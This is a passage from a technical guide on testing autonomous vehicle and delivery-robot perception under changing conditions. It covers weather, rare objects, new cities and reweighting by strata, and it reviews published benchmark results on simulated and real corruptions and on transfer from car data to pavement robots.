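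Each cell also needs enough different pedestrians, not just enough frames. The error bound from the first section gives a margin of 12 percentage points with 100 independent pedestrians and 5 with 600. The developer can build the same table for the lidar, replacing resolution with the number of beams and pixels with the average number of points. Deleting every second beam from the 32-beam recordings gives a first estimate for a 16-beam lidar, but a lidar from another manufacturer needs its own recordings.

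## Testing rare objects, weather and new places

A fleet can become less reliable when winter comes or when it starts work in another town, even if its cameras, lidars and computers are unchanged. The sensors still deliver measurements of the usual size at the usual rate, but the measurements show different things, or the same things in different proportions.

### When only the proportions change

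Suppose a detector flags 90% of the frames that contain a person in a wheelchair and 0.1% of the frames that don't. The table shows the results for a million frames.

| Frames with a wheelchair | Correct alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9,000 | 990 | 90% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |

Both rows describe the same detector, with the same recall and nearly the same number of false alarms. Precision is lower in the second row because there are far fewer correct alarms. To get back to 90% precision there, the developer would have to cut the false alarm rate from 0.1% to 0.001%. Raising the confidence threshold would achieve part of that cut, but the detector would miss more wheelchairs.

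Developers easily overlook this problem because they tend to test a rare class on recordings chosen to include it. If half the test frames show a wheelchair, precision is 99.9%. Because mAP depends on precision, two mAP scores are also not comparable if the objects occur at different frequencies in the two test sets.

Weather can have a similar effect on failures per kilometre. Suppose a system fails once per 100,000 km in clear weather and once per 1,000 km in heavy rain. If 1% of its driving is in heavy rain, its failure rate per kilometre is

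0.99 × 1/100,000 + 0.01 × 1/1,000 = 0.0000199

or one failure every 50,000 km. If the share of rain rises to 10%, the rate becomes 0.000109, or one failure every 9,200 km. The system fails 5.5 times as often, although it has become no worse in either kind of weather. The share of failures that happen in rain rises from 50% to 92%.

### Reweighting results for known conditions

The rain calculation is an example of a general formula. Divide the operating domain into conditions, which statisticians call strata. Let r_k be the error rate measured in stratum k, and q_k the share of future operation that will fall in it. The expected error rate is

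R = Σ q_k × r_k

The tester can get the same result by weighting each test example in the stratum by q_k / p_k, where p_k is the stratum's share of the test data. For example, if heavy rain has a p_k of 1% and a q_k of 10%, each heavy-rain example counts ten times.

When a condition is absent from the test data, p_k is zero, so the weight is undefined and r_k is unknown. Suppose a detector misses 3% of pedestrians in the conditions tested, and 5% of the pedestrians it encounters next year will be in snow, where nobody has made recordings. The overall miss rate will be 0.95 × 3% plus 0.05 × the unknown miss rate in snow. It could be anywhere between 2.85% and 7.85%, and more recordings in dry weather would not narrow that range.

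A test that includes very little of a condition can be more misleading than one that includes none. A 10,000 km test with 1% heavy rain contains 100 km of rain, in which the system above would fail 0.1 times on average. About nine in ten such tests would record no failure in rain. If one of those tests recorded a failure in clear weather, the formula would predict fewer failures as the share of rain increased.

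Reweighting also fails if "rain" meant drizzle in the recordings and means a downpour in the new town.

### Rare objects, degraded images and new places

These three problems often occur together, but they need different tests.

The image of a rare object may be sharp, but the training data contains few examples of the object, and the tester has few to score. The tester needs more examples, and to count false alarms, also needs long stretches of ordinary driving without the object.

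In a degraded image, the object is familiar, but fog, darkness or a dirty lens has removed information about it. Testers can compare the same scene with and without the degradation, as in the tests of input rate and image size.

A new place changes many things at once. Vehicle sizes differ, which was the main reason a lidar detector trained in Germany scored badly on American cars. There may also be more cyclists, or different traffic rules, which change the correct output. A tester can't record the same scene in two towns, so each place needs its own recordings.

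Night driving degrades sensor input and may also be rare in the training data. *Data Shift of Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Xu, 2025) isolated the effect of the share of night images in the training data. Xu trained the same small detector, YOLOv5s, on five sets of 40,000 real images from BDD100K, a large American driving dataset, and tested each version only on night images. In a second round, Xu added artificial night images that a neural network had made from daytime ones.

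| Night images in training | mAP at night | mAP at night with artificial images |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.8 | 37.9 |
| 5,000 | 41.9 | 44.3 |
| 10,000 | 43.4 | 45.5 |
| 15,000 | 44.1 | 45.4 |
| 20,000 | 45.5 | 45.7 |

The first 5,000 night images accounted for 10.1 of the 13.7 points gained between the first row and the last. A condition can therefore be fairly rare in the training data without much harm, as long as it isn't absent. Artificial images helped most when the training set had no real night images, but they helped less than 5,000 real ones did. The network that made them was also trained on 4,386 real night images, though these didn't need labels. Xu reports only night scores, so the study doesn't show how much daytime accuracy the detector lost as night images replaced daytime ones.

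### Controlled changes in SHIFT

Real recordings rarely show the same amount of traffic in every kind of weather, so it is hard to tell whether the weather or the traffic caused an error. A simulator can change one condition at a time. Sun, Segu and colleagues used the CARLA simulator to produce *SHIFT*, a dataset of 2.5 million labelled frames from 8 locations. They varied cloud, rain, fog, time of day, vehicle and pedestrian density, and camera direction.

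In 4,250 of SHIFT's sequences, each 50 s long, conditions stay fixed, so they differ only between drives. In the other 600, conditions change gradually during the drive, for example from day to night and back, at three different rates. These sequences mainly test models that adapt while they drive. SHIFT has no sudden changes within a drive, such as entering a tunnel, so developers have to test those separately.

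The table shows results for models trained only on clear daytime scenes. The detector is Faster R-CNN. The segmentation model, DRN-D, assigns a class to every pixel, and its score is the average overlap between the predicted and true areas of each class.

| Task | Clear day | Overcast | Rain | Fog | Dawn or dusk | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection (mAP) | 46.9 | 41.1 | 41.3 | 21.0 | 37.3 | 15.4 |
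| Segmentation | 83.6 | 79.4 | 54.6 | 62.4 | 60.8 | 42.8 |

Night was the worst condition for both tasks. The detector lost more of its score in fog (55%) than in rain (12%), while the segmentation model lost more in rain (35%) than in fog (25%). There is no general order of difficulty, so testing one model in the system can't replace testing another. SHIFT also makes all combinations of conditions equally common. This helps when comparing conditions, but an average over the whole dataset would need reweighting to describe any real town.

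Sun and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with real images from BDD100K and found that the methods ranked similarly and declined in similar conditions. The results agreed less well on calibration error, the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. For the simplest confidence measure, calibration error rose from 3.3% on clear days to 64.3% in rain in SHIFT, but fell from 9.6% to 7.7% in the real images. At night it was high in both, at 64.7% in SHIFT and 48.6% in the real images. A developer who used the simulated rain to set a confidence threshold would have greatly overestimated the calibration error in real rain.

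### Corrupted and missing cameras

A cheaper method is to take ordinary recordings and damage them with software. The largest competition of this kind was held in 2024. *The RoboDrive Challenge* (Kong, Xie and colleagues, 2024) reports that 140 teams registered to build models that would withstand 18 kinds of image corruption, including fog, snow, blur, sensor noise and compression. The rules forbade training on similar corruptions. The main detection track used the nuScenes detection score, which is half mAP and half a measure of errors in position, size, direction, speed and other attributes.

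| Corruption | Baseline | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| All 18 | 22.8 | 52.1 |
| Gaussian noise | 20.6 | 71.2 |
| Snow | 28.0 | 62.3 |
| Low light | 34.9 | 65.3 |
| Fog | 21.4 | 36.7 |
| Excess brightness | 28.5 | 39.5 |

The winner more than doubled the baseline's score. Kong and colleagues call this a 56% improvement, but they divided the gain by the winner's score instead of the baseline's. The gain was 51 points for noise but 15 for fog, where the second-placed team scored slightly higher than the winner. Several of the top teams used larger and newer image networks than the baseline, and the results table has no column for undamaged images, so part of the gain may come from better detection in general rather than greater robustness.

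The organisers also described camera failures as part of the challenge, but the published tables include results only for corrupted images, not for missing ones. In the track for camera-lidar detectors, which included lidar faults such as dropped points and dead beams, the best team raised mAP from 21.6 to 39.5.

*M²-Occ* (2026) tests models that divide the space around a car into small cubes and predict what occupies each one. It adds a method for coping with missing camera views. With the rear camera missing, the method raised the overlap between predicted and true occupied space from 23.5% to 27.9% in one model. However, the overlap fell from 8.7% to 6.0% for pedestrians and from 7.4% to 5.5% for traffic cones. Large surfaces such as the road dominate the overall figure, so a developer who looked only at that figure would miss that the method made the model worse at detecting people behind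 the car.

A detector that handles degraded images well may not be the best when a sensor is missing entirely. In *SB-BEVFusion* (2026), a version of the paper's camera-lidar detector did slightly better than its rivals with simulated fog in the camera images, and the method held up well with lidar alone. With cameras alone, a different detector, UniBEV, was clearly the best. Test reports therefore need separate rows for degraded images and missing sensors.

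Some tests have also begun to degrade data from several sensors at once. In *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?* (2026), simulated fog blurs camera images and removes distant lidar points, while simulated snow adds false lidar points. *Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather* (2026) combines conditions such as fog, rain, falling snow, snow on the ground and low light. For each recorded street scene, it creates 10 images with one condition, 36 with two and 56 with three. Testing each condition alone can miss how much harm they do together, as with the shuttle's smaller images and lower camera.

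### Planners in unfamiliar cities

*Shift & Drift* (Canevaro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well driving software works in new places. It ran planners trained or tuned on recordings from the US and Singapore in 1,182 simulated scenarios, built from drone recordings of four German cities and San Francisco. The planners received a list of the objects around them, with positions and speeds, so the test shows how much can go wrong in a new place even without perception errors, but does not measure perception itself.

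The score runs from 0 to 100 and combines safety, progress, comfort and obedience to traffic rules. In this version of the test, other road users repeat their recorded movements.

| Planner | Familiar cities | New scenarios | Sindelfingen | Berlin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaRL | 93.9 | 72.6 | 73.5 | 73.3 |
| PDM-Closed | 92.8 | 48.1 | 27.2 | 54.6 |
| Diffusion Planner | 89.9 | 37.5 | 49.2 | 26.6 |
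| PLUTO | 92.9 | 36.7 | 11.9 | 62.0 |
| PlanTF | 84.3 | 34.0 | 28.8 | 44.1 |
| Human driver | 96.4 | 90.7 | 88.4 | 85.0 |

Four of the planners scored within 4 points of each other in familiar cities, but their scores differed by up to 36 points in the new scenarios. CaRL, which learned by trial and error in simulation, did best. CaRL and PDM-Closed, which follows hand-written rules, each completed 89.25% of scenarios without an at-fault collision. CaRL's lead came mainly from getting further along the route.

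The overall scores also depend on how many scenarios each city supplied. Sindelfingen, where PLUTO had its lowest score and Diffusion Planner its highest, supplied 490 of the 1,182 scenarios, enough to put Diffusion Planner slightly ahead overall. If all five cities count equally, PLUTO scores 46.9 and Diffusion Planner 33.1. An operator should therefore reweight the results to match its own routes before choosing a planner.

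Canevaro and colleagues loosened several scoring thresholds for the new scenarios, for example by accepting shorter times to collision. Under the original thresholds, the human drivers' score fell from about 90 to 65 because ordinary manoeuvres in crowded streets counted as violations. The change is reasonable, but the first two columns of the table therefore use slightly different scales, and the planners' real losses are probably larger than they look. The experiment also can't separate the effects of street layout, crowding and local driving habits. A city in a familiar country can be difficult too, as PLUTO's score of 59.5 in San Francisco shows.

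### Does simulated weather predict real failures?

Most of the weather tests above used images altered by software, but artificial fog may confuse a model in ways that real fog does not, and vice versa.

Fog simulators usually mix the clear picture with the colour of the fog. If J is the brightness of a pixel in clear air, A the brightness of the fog and d the distance to the object, the foggy pixel is

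I = J × t + A × (1 − t), with t = exp(−βd)

The coefficient β sets the density of the fog. If visibility is 100 m, meaning that 5% of the contrast remains at that distance, β is 0.03 per metre. An object 20 m away keeps 55% of its contrast and one 50 m away keeps 22%. The formula requires the distance of every pixel, which the software has to estimate. In its simplest form, it leaves out halos around headlights, uneven banks of fog and water on the lens. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *S2R-Bench*, similarly criticise simulated snow because it does not cover parked cars or freeze onto the sensors. They recorded real snow and fog around Beijing and simulated matching conditions on clean recordings so that others could compare the two.

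Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested the objection directly in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* They took many segmentation models trained on clear German street scenes, scored them on both artificially corrupted images and real photographs taken in bad conditions, and calculated how well one set of scores predicted the other.

| Artificial corruption | Real condition | Correlation between models' scores |
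|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 kinds | All | 0.76 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

A correlation of 0.87 means that the artificial scores account for about 75% of the variation in the real ones, while 0.35 means about 12%. The objection therefore largely holds for this kind of fog but not for snow. Artificial frost predicted performance in real fog better than artificial fog did. Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that the average over many corruptions is a reliable proxy for real conditions, but that holds only for choosing between models, because a developer can't work out from a correlation how many pedestrians the chosen model will miss in real snow.

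Realistic-looking images are not necessarily more useful for training. Mohamed and Huang (2026), in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, built a fog simulator whose images people preferred to those of an established method in 93% of comparisons. But detectors trained with standard settings on its images and then on real fog did worse in real fog than detectors trained only on real fog. Training ten times faster in the second stage produced a gain instead, but of at most 1.2 points of mAP. *FogDrive* (2026), which presents a simulated dataset with three densities of fog, advises users to confirm any result with real measurements.

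Tests on a real car provide a stronger argument for artificial corruptions. In *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026) took a network that steers from camera images and trained it further on images with artificial noise, blur, weather and other distortions. They then had each network steer a Volkswagen Passat along a 450 m street, three times in each of four real conditions: a wet road, mud on the windscreen, low sun and raindrops. The original network completed 1 of its 12 runs, and the retrained one completed all 12. The distortions were often crude, so the extra training seems to have made the network less sensitive to disturbances in general. The tests took place on the street where the network had learned to drive, so the result may not hold elsewhere.

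The same study found that errors on recordings are a poor guide to failures on the road, even when the corruption is identical. Lambertenghi and colleagues altered the live sensor data while the car drove at 20 km/h. For the camera network, the correlation between steering error on recordings and failure on the road was 0.56. Artificial raindrops caused more than twice the steering error of image compression on recordings, but on the road the car finished the route with the heaviest raindrops and oversteered under compression.

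For a second, lidar-based detection system, the correlation between lost detections and failures was only 0.40. Randomly removing lidar points left 74% of the detections on average, and the car still completed the route at the highest intensity. Adding noise to the points left 94%, but one run ended in a collision after a tenth of the route. During the drives, the system briefly lost and then regained detections of parked vehicles. These gaps barely change the detection count, but a planner has to react to them.

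Artificial corruption is therefore good for finding weaknesses, comparing versions of a model and testing many combinations with little effort. Estimating the error rates r_k in the reweighting formula requires real recordings. A test set from the same simulator as the training data gives even weaker evidence of real-world performance. In Hossain, Ahammed and colleagues' *Impact Analysis of Data Drift Towards The Development of Safety-Critical Automotive System* (2024), training on simulated night, rain and tilted signs raised a traffic-sign detector's precision from 58% to 97.5%, but the test used four simulated images of each of eight signs.

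### A stratified test for the shuttle

The developer of the imaginary shuttle could test its pedestrian detector as follows.

1. Define the strata by what is likely to cause errors. The shuttle's operating domain covers day and street-lit night, dry weather and light rain, which gives four combinations. If it serves two towns, each town needs its own four. Rare kinds of pedestrian, such as wheelchair users and people in costume, get separate counts.

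2. Estimate the exposure, q_k, from the timetable, weather records and a count of people along the route. The share of pedestrians is a better measure than the share of hours, because fewer people walk about on a rainy night. The developer should make one estimate for the year and another for the worst month.

3. Oversample the rare strata. If the developer scores 2,000 pedestrians in their natural proportions, only 40 will be from rainy nights, and the error bound used earlier gives a margin of 19 percentage points. With 500 from each stratum, the margin is 5.5 points everywhere.

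4. Report each stratum separately, and set a limit for each one.

5. Reweight the results to the expected exposure. The miss rates and shares below are invented.

| Stratum | Missed pedestrians | Share over the year | Share in December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day, dry | 2% | 70% | 40% |
| Night, dry | 6% | 20% | 34% |
| Day, light rain | 5% | 8% | 12% |
| Night, light rain | 15% | 2% | 14% |
| **Reweighted miss rate** | | **3.3%** | **5.5%** |

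The unweighted average of the four miss rates is 7%, which is too high for either period because the test deliberately over-represents difficult cases.

To measure false alarms, the developer needs long ordinary drives in each stratum. The developer can then calculate the precision in service from the false alarm rate on these drives, the recall on the oversampled set and the expected frequency of the object, as in the wheelchair example.

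The limits in step 4 keep the developer from focusing on the wrong conditions. Halving the miss rate on dry days, from 2% to 1%, would lower the yearly figure by 0.7 points. Finding every pedestrian on rainy nights, when the shuttle now misses about one in seven, would lower it by only 0.3 points.

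## Moving a perception system from a car to a delivery robot

Delivery robots carry takeaway meals and groceries along pavements. Coco Robotics has been delivering around Logan Circle in Washington, according to WTOP News' *Your next DC food delivery could arrive via a WALL-E like robot* (2026). A developer may want to reuse a perception system trained on car recordings, because public driving datasets are larger than those from robots. Moving the system to a robot changes the distance travelled between frames, the size and detail of the input, and how often almost every object appears.

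### How the robot's input differs

*UADA3D* (Wozniak, Hansson and colleagues, 2024) uses recordings from LAURA, a delivery robot with one 16-beam lidar. For *Towards Robust Robot 3D Perception in Urban Environments*, Zhang, Eranki and colleagues (2023) drove a Husky, a wheeled research robot, around the University of Texas campus. *Perspective-Invariant 3D Object Detection* (2025) compares lidar recordings from cars, four-legged robots and drones. The table combines figures from these papers with camera heights and speeds assumed for the examples below.

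| | Car | Pavement robot |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 50 km/h | 1.5 m/s (5.4 km/h) |
| Camera height | 1.6 m | 0.5 m |
| Distance to labelled objects | Mostly 20–30 m | Under 15 m on LAURA, and mostly under 10 m for people |
| Roll and pitch | Under 5° | Up to 20° on a four-legged robot |
| Most common objects | Cars and adults | Pedestrians, trees, poles, railings and chairs on the Husky |

Lowering the camera causes a concept shift if the model estimates a person's distance from the point where their feet touch the ground. For a level camera at height c, that point appears fc/Z pixels below the horizon, where f is the focal length in pixels and Z is the distance. With f = 1,000, the feet of a person 10 m away appear 160 pixels below the horizon from a car camera at 1.6 m and 50 pixels below it from a robot camera at 0.5 m. A model trained at the car's camera height would estimate the person's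 distance from the robot as 32 m.

Tilt makes this worse. With its front wheels on a 5 cm ledge, a robot with 40 cm between its axles pitches by about 7°, while a car with 2.7 m between its axles pitches by 1°. Unless the software corrects for the tilt, its estimate of the height of an object 5 m away will be off by 63 cm on the robot and 9 cm on the car. The 20° in the table comes from a walking robot, so a wheeled one probably tilts less on smooth pavement.

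A sparse lidar can put more points on an object than a dense one if the object is closer. By the earlier formula for point density, a pedestrian 5 m from a 16-beam lidar receives about 280 points, compared with about 30 for one 25 m from a car's 64-beam lidar. However, very close objects may not fit in the lidar's field of view. At 1 m, a lidar that covers 30° vertically measures a strip only 54 cm high, so a pedestrian may appear as a pair of legs.

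The robot also has less room and battery power for computing. The Husky carried a desktop processor to record its sensor data and a laptop with a graphics processor for its depth cameras. Wozniak and colleagues tested IA-SSD, a detector that needs little memory, alongside the larger CenterPoint. When they trained both on labelled data from LAURA, IA-SSD reached an mAP of 44.1 and CenterPoint reached 48.4.

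### What low speed relaxes

Delivery robots typically travel at walking pace, and the researchers behind *Leveraging Sidewalk Robots for Walkability-Related Analyses* (2025) limited their robot's speed accordingly. At 1.5 m/s and 10 frames per second, a robot moves 15 cm between frames. With a deceleration of 2 m/s² and a delay of 150 ms, it stops in

1.5² / (2 × 2) + 1.5 × 0.15 = 0.79 m

The shuttle needed 18 m at 50 km/h, so the robot can work with a much shorter detection range and, for fixed obstacles, a lower frame rate.

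Nearby people still move quickly through the image. Suppose the camera has a 70° field of view in both directions and a pedestrian 1 m ahead walks sideways at 1.5 m/s. If the robot keeps moving forward, she leaves the picture after 0.27 s, or about three frames. She moves about 150 pixels between two frames, compared with 7.5 for a pedestrian 20 m away. With a 10 ms exposure, her movement alone blurs her image by 15 pixels. A level camera 0.5 m above the ground captures only the lowest 1.2 m of a person at that distance, so her head is outside the picture.

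Increasing the delay before braking from 150 to 300 ms lengthens the robot's stopping distance to 1.01 m, which is slightly too long to avoid a person who steps out 1 m ahead. Even though the robot moves at only 1.5 m/s, a cyclist approaching at 5 m/s closes the gap at 6.5 m/s.

Lowering the robot's frame rate cannot remove the mismatch with car data. At 3.6 frames per second, the robot would travel 42 cm between frames, the same as the average for the car in nuScenes. But a pedestrian walking at the robot's speed would also move 42 cm between frames, much further than pedestrians do in the car's recordings.

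### The University of Texas experiments

Zhang and colleagues published the UT Campus Object Dataset (CODa) in 2023. It contains 8.5 hours of indoor and outdoor driving, recorded 10 times per second by a 128-beam lidar and two cameras. People labelled 58 minutes of it with 1.3 million boxes in 53 classes, including doors, railings and emergency phones.

The researchers trained the lidar detector PV-RCNN on car data and tested it on CODa. The table gives mAP for cars, pedestrians and cyclists.

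| Training | Starting from nuScenes | Starting from Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Car data only | 15.5 | 43.1 |
| Car data, then robot data with generated labels | 10.8 | 34.4 |
| Car data, then robot data with human labels | 90.2 | 92.1 |

A detector trained only on labelled robot data scored 91.1, so starting from Waymo's data added just 1 point. In the second row, the detector produced its own labels for the robot data, and training on those labels made it worse. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the labels were poor because of the new viewpoint and lidar resolution.

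The scores above 90 probably overstate how well the detector would work in a new place. Each labelled drive supplied 70% of its frames for training and 15% for testing, so the test frames show streets, and probably parked cars, that also appear in the training frames. These scores also cover only three classes. PV-RCNN's mAP across all the labelled classes was 26.1.

The researchers removed beams from the same recordings to measure the effect of lidar resolution. Each row below is a detector trained at one resolution, and each column is a test resolution.

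| Trained on | 16 beams | 32 beams | 64 beams | 128 beams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 beams | 73.3 | 63.2 | 47.4 | 18.9 |
| 32 beams | 48.0 | 76.9 | 69.4 | 56.6 |
| 64 beams | 22.1 | 64.8 | 84.5 | 77.5 |
| 128 beams | 12.2 | 45.8 | 75.4 | 91.3 |

A detector trained on sparse data performed worse on denser data, as in the Arizona intersection experiment. In that experiment the lidar's manufacturer also changed, but here all the data came from one lidar, so a change in density alone can cause a large drop in performance.

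The table also helps to explain the poor transfer from Waymo, whose main lidar has 64 beams. When tested on 128-beam robot data, a detector trained on 64-beam robot data scored about 14 points lower than one trained on 128-beam data, while the Waymo detector scored 48 points lower. Lidar density therefore probably explains less than a third of the Waymo detector's loss, and the rest comes from differences in viewpoint, surroundings and objects, and from the overlap between training and test drives.

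A test on JRDB, a dataset from a different robot with a 32-beam lidar, avoids the overlap. The scores are F1 for pedestrian detection within 25 m, on a scale from 0 to 100. "Extra augmentation" means additional random scaling and rotation of objects during training.

| Training data | Extra augmentation | F1 on JRDB |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | No | 25.9 |
| CODa, 128 beams | No | 27.8 |
| CODa, 32 beams | No | 31.4 |
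| CODa, 32 beams | Yes | 35.1 |
| JRDB | No | 38.2 |

In Zhang and colleagues' main comparison, the CODa detector scores 35.1 against 25.9, but only the CODa detector had the extra augmentation. Without it, the advantage falls from 9.2 to 5.5 points, and to 1.9 with all 128 beams. Data from one robot does help on another, but a developer who reuses that data without matching the lidar may gain very little.

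### Transfer to a delivery robot and a walking robot

Wozniak and colleagues tested whether unlabelled recordings from LAURA could replace labelled ones. Their method trains a second network to classify the features of each detected object as coming from car or robot data. The detector learns to find objects while making that classification as hard as possible, so that its features become similar for car and robot data. The table gives CenterPoint's mAP on LAURA's data. The simulated data come from a simulated car.

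| Labelled training data | Without adaptation | With adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| nuScenes, 32 beams | 7.5 | 16.8 |
| KITTI, 64 beams | 24.4 | 40.1 |
| Simulated, 64 beams | 5.4 | 28.9 |
| Simulated, 16 beams | 15.1 | 41.5 |

CenterPoint trained on labelled robot data scored 48.4 mAP. For the detector trained on KITTI, adaptation closed 65% of the gap to that score. *UADA3D* reports 37%, which doesn't match its own mAP values. Two of the four rival methods made the KITTI-trained detector slightly worse, so developers need some labelled robot data, at least to test the adapted detector.

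Adaptation also produced smaller gains for pedestrians and cyclists, the people a pavement robot meets most, than for vehicles. Starting from the simulated 64-beam data, it raised average precision from 1.1 to 44.5 for vehicles, but only from 3.0 to 20.7 for pedestrians and from 12.0 to 21.4 for cyclists.

The unadapted detector scored 48.2 for vehicles when the test compared boxes from above and ignored their height, so it had located many vehicles on the ground but misjudged their vertical position or height. *Perspective-Invariant 3D Object Detection* reports a similar result for PV-RCNN, which was trained on car recordings and tested on a four-legged robot. Its score fell from 63.3 to 45.2 when boxes were compared from above, but from 56.6 to 22.9 in 3D. The score from above may be more relevant for a robot that only has to steer around obstacles, but one that has to pass under a barrier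 or an open van door also needs the height.

Randomly tilting the car recordings during training makes a detector less sensitive to the robot's movement. This raised the 3D score of PV-RCNN++, a related detector, from 22.4 to 31.1 on the four-legged robot and lowered it by only 0.4 points on cars. Correcting the geometry gives only part of the possible gain. In a separate test with the detector Voxel R-CNN, simulating tilt and shifting the robot's data to a car's sensor height raised the score from 31.2 to 36.1. Aligning the detector's internal features then raised it to 44.8.

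The newest results are in *SimFuse3D* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). When a detector generates a label for unlabelled robot data, the box may be in the right place but contain only a few points. The method finds a similar car in the labelled data, turns it to match the robot's viewing direction and inserts its points into the box. This raised PV-RCNN's 3D score on the four-legged robot from 36.7 without adaptation to 48.8, compared with 47.2 for the previous best method. The experiments covered only cars, so it is unclear whether the method works for pedestrians, whose shapes vary much more.

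### Kerbs, dogs and wheelchairs

Even with perfect transfer, a model can't learn classes that the car data lack or don't separate. *PMMA* (2026) criticises widely used driving datasets for grouping pedestrians who use mobility aids with those who don't. A wheelchair user needs more width than a person on foot and can't step off the kerb to get past a robot, so the planner needs the distinction. *GuideTWSI* (2026) finds that tactile paving, the raised surface that guides blind people, is severely underrepresented in urban datasets. A robot that doesn't recognise this paving may park on it.

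*Monocular 3D Occupancy Perception for Robots on Sidewalks via Hybrid 2D–3D Learning* (Ma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a pavement dataset, Sidewalk3D, and a model, WalkOCC, developed with Coco Robotics. From one fisheye image, WalkOCC predicts what occupies each 10 cm cube in a space 10 m long, 10 m wide and 5 m high. Its training labels came from software that combined camera and lidar data. The table gives the percentage overlap between predicted and true cubes.

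| Class | Training labels | WalkOCC |
|---|---|---|
| Pavement | 80.7 | 38.1 |
| Pedestrian | 64.4 | 14.6 |
| Kerb | 42.7 | 12.9 |
| Cyclist | 13.7 | 4.2 |
| Animal | 43.4 | 0.2 |

WalkOCC had the best average score of the six models tested, but it barely detected animals. The software that made the labels did much better on animals, so the sensors had recorded them. Too few examples, the lack of lidar, or both may explain WalkOCC's low score. The measure is strict. If the model places a kerb that is one cube high one cube too low, it scores zero for that kerb. In a separate test, increasing the cubes' side length from 10 to 20 cm raised the average score over all classes from 16.3 to 20.5.

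Ma and colleagues also trained WalkOCC only on daytime recordings from a tourist area, plus 2,200 extra images without 3D labels. Its average overlap in that area was 18.9% by day and 8.6% by night, or 5.7% by night without the extra images. A robot that delivers dinners in winter works mostly in the dark, so its developer should treat night as an ordinary condition.

### Separating the causes of a loss

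If the shuttle's developer runs its detector on a robot and the score drops sharply, the developer can't tell from that result alone which change was responsible. Making a series of recordings, with only a few things changed each time, can narrow down the cause. Before the robot is ready, a person can make some of these recordings by pushing the sensors along the pavement on a trolley.

| Recording | What is new |
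|---|---|
| Shuttle's sensors on the shuttle, on the road | Nothing |
| Shuttle's sensors at 1.6 m on a trolley, on the pavement | Surroundings, objects, distances and speed |
| The same sensors at 0.5 m | Viewpoint |
| Robot's sensors at 0.5 m on the trolley | Resolution, point density and field of view |
| Robot's sensors on the moving robot | Vibration, onboard delay and the robot's own choices |

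The developer should score the system's performance on pedestrians, wheelchair users, dogs and kerbs separately at every step, and keep some streets entirely out of the training data. A large loss in the third row suggests that the geometry should be corrected, and a large loss in the fourth suggests that the resolution should be matched.

### What reported incidents reveal about their causes

People, rather than perception errors, caused many of the incidents reported in 2026. The Business Times' *This robot will deliver your food, if it doesn't get smashed first* (2026) describes a crowd in Los Angeles beating a robot, a man in Miami trying to throw one off a bridge and three men in Sacramento toppling another. The robot's design made these failures worse, because a toppled robot can't stand up again. Its camera stream is then also far outside the training data, with the horizon vertical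 or missing.

McClure (2026), in *The biggest issues with delivery robots are exactly what you'd think*, complains that delivery robots too often act as if they didn't know the rules of the road or pavement. The cause is unknown. A robot that crosses on red may have misread the signal, or read it correctly but had no rule for it. Robots also have to plan around pedestrians, and *SidewalkBench* (2026), which tests camera-based navigation in simulated streets, finds that current models have major weaknesses in understanding pedestrian behaviour and in reliability on long routes.

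A robot's conflicts with wheelchair users and its stops on rail crossings are especially hard to diagnose from video, because very different faults look the same from the outside. Investigators can use the robot's log to tell these faults apart.

| Event | Perception fault | Planning fault | Remote-operation fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot blocks a wheelchair user | No detection, or a box much narrower than the chair | Correct detection, but a path that leaves too little room | Operator responds late or steers into the gap |
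| Robot stops on a rail crossing | Missed rails, or a false obstacle ahead | Robot enters without space to leave on the far side | Connection fails during the crossing |

A fifth possible explanation for the second event is that a wheel jammed in the rail groove, a problem that retraining the model would not help with. Without the log or an operator's account, an investigator should record the cause as unknown.

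### Missing data on robot fleets

Outsiders can begin to calculate a failure rate for Waymo's cars from its count of nearly 200 million driverless miles, but research datasets from pavement robots don't allow this. *Learning Sidewalk Autopilot from Multi-Scale Imitation with Corrective Behavior Expansion* (2026) describes one of the larger datasets, 3,040 one-minute drives by Coco robots in several US cities. That is about 50 hours, or 270 km at 1.5 m/s. People steered the robots remotely, and the researchers removed drives with unwanted movements such as reversing. Both choices make sense for teaching a model to drive, but they mean the data can't show how often an autonomous robot fails.

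Privacy rules limit what researchers can share. The Stockholm robot in *Leveraging Sidewalk Robots for Walkability-Related Analyses* stores no raw images or video, to comply with European data protection law. Counts of events reveal much less about passers-by than video does, so an operator could publish them even where it can't publish video. To judge a fleet, a city would need the hours and distance driven, the share driven under remote control, and the number of collisions, blocked paths and rescues, with separate figures for day, night and bad weather.

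Failure rates for delivery robots and cars should not be compared by distance alone. A robot moving at 1.5 m/s covers 5.4 km in an hour, while a car at 50 km/h covers 50 km. If each failed once every 1,000 hours, the robot would have about nine times as many failures per kilometre. The robot may also pass hundreds of people an hour at arm's length, and failures per person passed would better measure the risk to them. Failures involving wheelchair users would need a separate count, because there are too few wheelchair users to affect the overall rate.

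## Retraining the model and adapting it while it drives

Once tests have shown which change in the input causes errors, the developer can collect new recordings, label them, retrain the model and release a new version. This usually takes weeks or longer. In test-time adaptation, software on the vehicle can change the model within seconds, using unlabelled sensor data as it arrives. The developer can also leave the model unchanged and transform the input to resemble the training data.

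### Retraining on fleet recordings

Suppose the imaginary shuttle starts work in a second town, where many people ride cargo bikes. Its developer would go through five steps.

1. Select recordings. One camera at 20 frames per second produces 576,000 frames in an eight-hour day, far more than people can label. The developer picks a few thousand, spaced well apart because neighbouring frames are nearly identical.
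2. Label them. A cyclist who is a blur at 60 m may be obvious a few seconds later, and a tracker can carry the label back to the earlier frames for a person to check.
3. Retrain on old and new recordings together, because a network trained only on the new ones can lose accuracy in the old conditions. The same run can include varied frame rates and image sizes.
4. Compare the new version with the old one on every condition in the operating domain.
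5. Release the new version in stages.

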